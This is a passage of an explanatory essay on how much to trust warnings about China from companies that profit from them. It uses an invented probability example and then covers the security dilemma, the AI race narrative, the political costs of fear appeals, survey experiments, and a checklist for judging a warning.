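The further behind Chinese companies were, the less American laboratories would risk by waiting or by taking time for safety tests. Someone who wants American laboratories to slow down therefore has a reason to want Chinese ones to be short of chips. If the chip controls failed, waiting would be harder to justify unless China agreed to wait too.

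## How much to trust a warning from someone who profits from it

A company that sells drones has a reason to warn about China whether or not the danger is severe. How strongly its warning supports the claim of severe danger depends on how much more likely the company would be to give it if the danger were severe than if it were not.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a threat is severe. A company that sells the remedy then warns that the threat is severe. The company would give this warning 95 percent of the time if the threat were severe and 90 percent of the time if it were not.

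In 1,000 hypothetical situations of this kind, the threat is severe in 300, and the company warns in 285 of those. The threat is not severe in the other 700, but the company still warns in 630 of them. Of the 915 warnings the official hears, 285 are correct, or about 31 percent. A warning should therefore raise the official's estimate only from 30 percent to about 31 percent.

Suppose a neutral analyst warns 80 percent of the time if the threat is severe and 20 percent of the time if it is not. The analyst gives 240 correct warnings and 140 false ones, so a warning should raise the estimate to about 63 percent. The analyst misses more severe threats than the company does but raises fewer false alarms.

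| Source | Warns if severe | Warns if not severe | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Neutral analyst | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

A seller's reassurance is more informative than its warning, because a company that plays down a danger may be giving up sales. Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, cite research on a similar effect in politics, where leaders are more believable when they go "against type", as when a Democrat takes a hard line on China.

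Independent warnings from ten sellers would raise the estimate to about 42 percent. But companies in one industry share investors and incentives and read the same reports, so ten warnings from them may provide little more evidence than one.

The calculation applies to sincere sellers as well as dishonest ones, but only when the warning comes without evidence. If the company shows the official a satellite photograph of a new shipyard, the official can check it, though the company may have left out less alarming photographs.

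Nobody knows how often Anduril or Palantir would warn about China if it were harmless. In the Cato Institute chapter, Friedman points out that prudent warnings are hard to tell from inflated ones when the speaker's job is to warn. Neutral sources are also hard to find. An intelligence officer, for example, sells nothing but may still fear being blamed for a missed attack more than being embarrassed by a false alarm.

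### When a weak warning is enough

Preparing for a threat makes sense when its probability, multiplied by the loss that preparing would avoid, exceeds the cost of preparing. If preparing costs 100 and would avoid a loss of 400, the threshold is 100 divided by 400, or 25 percent. Even the seller's 31 percent is above that, but so was the official's original 30 percent, so the official should have prepared before the company said anything.

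The answer changes if the product works less well than promised. If the company's drones prevented only half of the loss, they would save 200, and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The drones would then be a bad purchase at 31 percent, though a product that prevented the whole loss for the same price would still be a good one.

Preparing can also provoke the rival. If the rival's reaction raises the total cost from 100 to 200, while the loss avoided stays at 400, the threshold is again 50 percent. The official should then act on the analyst's warning but not on the seller's less reliable one.

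Some scholars think leaders should exaggerate certain dangers because the public would otherwise do too little about them. *Democratic Alarmism*, a philosophy paper, finds versions of this view among both realists and liberals. The realist John Mearsheimer argues that leaders resort to fear when honest argument fails to make the public see a serious threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people worry too much about vivid but unlikely dangers, such as plane crashes, and too little about distant but likely ones, such as illness from a poor diet. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would let a politician call a hurricane a "monster storm" to persuade people to evacuate.

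Exaggerating makes warnings less credible, even when the cause is good. If the neutral analyst began to warn in 95 percent of severe cases and 60 percent of the others, a warning would mean only a 40 percent chance that the case was severe. That is below the 50 percent threshold, so the official would ignore warnings that used to justify action. The hurricane is also a poor model for a rival state, because a storm doesn't grow stronger in response to preparations, as a rival might.

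### When preparing makes the danger worse

The security dilemma, which may have fed the Soviet missile build-up, could also arise over Taiwan. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022). If the United States put long-range drones on Okinawa to defend Taiwan, Chinese planners might order more missiles because the drones could also hit Chinese ports. American companies could then cite those missiles as proof that the country needs more drones.

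The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that states seeking to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because they can now attack others, and too little because others arm in response. The NonZero Newsletter, which quotes the passage, adds that this arms spiral can start even when both sides see each other clearly, because a peaceful government may not stay peaceful.

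The claim that the AI race narrative could be self-fulfilling, by pushing China into a race it had not planned, follows the same logic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI is especially prone to this because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how far ahead the other is. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the narrative also reduces international agreements on AI to toothless statements of principle, which may close off a way out of the race.

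If China launched a national AGI program in 2028, the companies that had warned of one would appear to have been right, and it would be hard to tell whether their warnings had helped cause it. The claim that such warnings can be self-fulfilling is less convincing for ships and missiles, because China's build-up began long before the startups' campaigns.

The standard reply is that visible weakness can invite attack. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its ice patrol ship in the South Atlantic, and the next year Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Many historians think the announcement helped persuade Argentina's rulers that Britain would not fight. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the general pattern, in which a government makes concessions to calm a rival, but the rival behaves worse and stops believing the government's later threats.

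Which danger is greater depends on the rival. In *Fear Factor* (2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes "greedy" states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but an insecure one may become more dangerous if others arm against it. China could be both, since it wants Taiwan and also fears American power. According to Good Authority, a political science site, most scholars think that both spirals and failed deterrence cause wars, but research offers little guidance on when to expect each. In the invented example, deterrence would make preparing more worthwhile and provocation would make it less so, and the official would have to estimate both effects.

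Buying plainly defensive weapons may not reassure the other side's public. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Mark Bell and Kai Quek ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They found that prompting people to think about trade ties, nuclear weapons, or the difference between offensive and defensive weapons did not easily reduce their sense of threat. In another pair of surveys, Quek and two colleagues found that asking people to take the other side's perspective could backfire. These surveys did not test generals or political leaders, who may judge weapons more carefully than the public does.

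### What appeals to fear of China have won and cost

Rosenberg, a former White House and State Department official, weighed the benefits and drawbacks of such appeals in the 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment. The clearest benefit is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States. It passed with votes from both parties after supporters presented it as an answer to Beijing. Fear of China also helped the Biden administration win allies' cooperation, though the administration chose its words carefully to avoid alarming them.

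The evidence that a foreign threat unites Americans is weaker. According to one study Rosenberg cites, the boost to a president's approval may last only a week or two.

One risk for a politician who warns of a threat is entrapment, in which opponents use the warnings to demand more than the politician wanted. In 1947 President Truman warned of a global communist threat to win money for Greece and Turkey. Republicans then asked why he was not doing more for the Nationalists in China's civil war. To save his plan for rebuilding Europe, Truman approved aid to the Nationalists in 1948, although he had said it would be "pouring money down a rat hole".

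Fear of a foreign country can also hurt people at home. According to a research center Rosenberg cites, anti-Asian hate crimes rose 339 percent in 2021, after President Trump had blamed China for COVID. The reaction to a pandemic is a poor guide to how people would react to warnings about missiles, but Rosenberg expects overheated politics to cause more such attacks even if leaders speak carefully. Fear of China is also likely to strain alliances and raise the risk of conflict with it.

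These historical cases have no comparison group, so they can't show that the CHIPS Act would have failed without the China argument. Car factories were short of chips in 2021, which gave Congress another reason to act.

Rosenberg writes about politicians, but a company suffers fewer of these consequences. Truman had to spend money on a policy he thought hopeless. If a drone maker's warnings push Congress into buying too many drones, the company profits from the extra orders, which taxpayers fund. A company therefore has much less reason to follow Rosenberg's advice to politicians, which is to describe the threat "as accurately and narrowly as possible" and not to attach it to unrelated policies.

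### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

Few experiments address this question, and the most direct one dates from 2019. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, describes a survey in which every participant was told that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article. In one version, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. In a third, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to common humanity.

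In one survey, a call to stay ahead of China changed people's views very little. Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, according to GovAI. But a similar warning from Hawking had little effect, so the result may be partly due to chance or to who gave the warning. Because the comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, the survey could not measure the effect of that claim.

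In a newer experiment on warnings about China in general, Yeung and Xu surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023. Some read that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military. Yeung and Xu attributed the warning to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Readers in both parties became more supportive of assertive policies, including higher military spending, whichever source was named.

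Yet the readers did not become significantly more likely to see China as a threat. Most may already have believed it, and the text may only have reminded them of China when they answered questions about spending. If so, a company can gain from mentioning China without persuading anyone of anything new. But the survey did not test how long the effect lasted, and none of the messengers had anything to sell.

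Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. In *Effect of geostrategic competition on public attitudes to aid*, Australians who read about China's growing role as an aid donor in the Pacific became less hostile to foreign aid. In *The Consequences of International Comparisons for Public Support of K–12 Education*, Americans prompted to think about international competition rated their local schools lower but did not become more interested in spending on them.

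Opinion polls don't show whether companies' warnings caused people's views. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Recent advertising may not explain this, because Americans in GovAI's much older survey already rated China's AI research slightly higher than their own country's.

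How important people say it is for the U.S. to lead in AI depends on the survey question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10, a threshold barely above the middle of the scale. Pew found that 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important.

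When polls ask voters to choose between staying ahead of China in AI and making AI safer, voters tend to choose safety. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result, but a campaign by artists and other creative workers who want limits on AI paid for that poll. Fear of China can also make an international agreement more appealing. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if America regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

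However, voters don't choose the Pentagon's drones, and none of these studies tested the officials who do. The studies also didn't test whether people discount a warning when they know the speaker is selling something.

### How to check a warning

A reader who can't measure a company's bias can still check its claim. A true warning may fail the check, but then the reader needs better evidence from another source.

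The first thing to look for in a warning is a probability, preferably with a date. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The greatest of several risks can still be small, so an official can't tell from this phrase whether the risk exceeds a threshold of 25 or 50 percent. "China could invade by 2027" has a date but no probability, and it would be true even if the chance were 1 percent.

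A fair account covers the rival's weaknesses as well as its strengths, as the CSIS report on the PLA does. A sales document that mentions only China's strengths can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and so can a critic who mentions only the weaknesses.

The claim should also be one that could be proved wrong. Other people can check Brose's figures on shipyards and missile orders by counting ships and reading budgets. A report carried by ArcaMax quotes Representative Andy Barr telling a House hearing that America is "on the precipice of losing the AI race". Experts told the reporter that the race has no finish line in sight, so it is hard to say what would prove Barr wrong. It helps to ask what the speaker would expect to see in two years if the danger were smaller than claimed. The Air Force had no good answer to that question during the missile gap.

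Finally, even if the warning is true, the remedy has to fit the danger. Barr was talking about China's new coal-fired power plants. If electricity is the problem, the answer is more electricity, not fewer safety tests or more drones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that takes the Chinese threat very seriously, applies this check to AI laws in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*. It wants America to win the race, but denies that China would win by having less oversight, and wants Congress to pass federal standards before overriding state rules.
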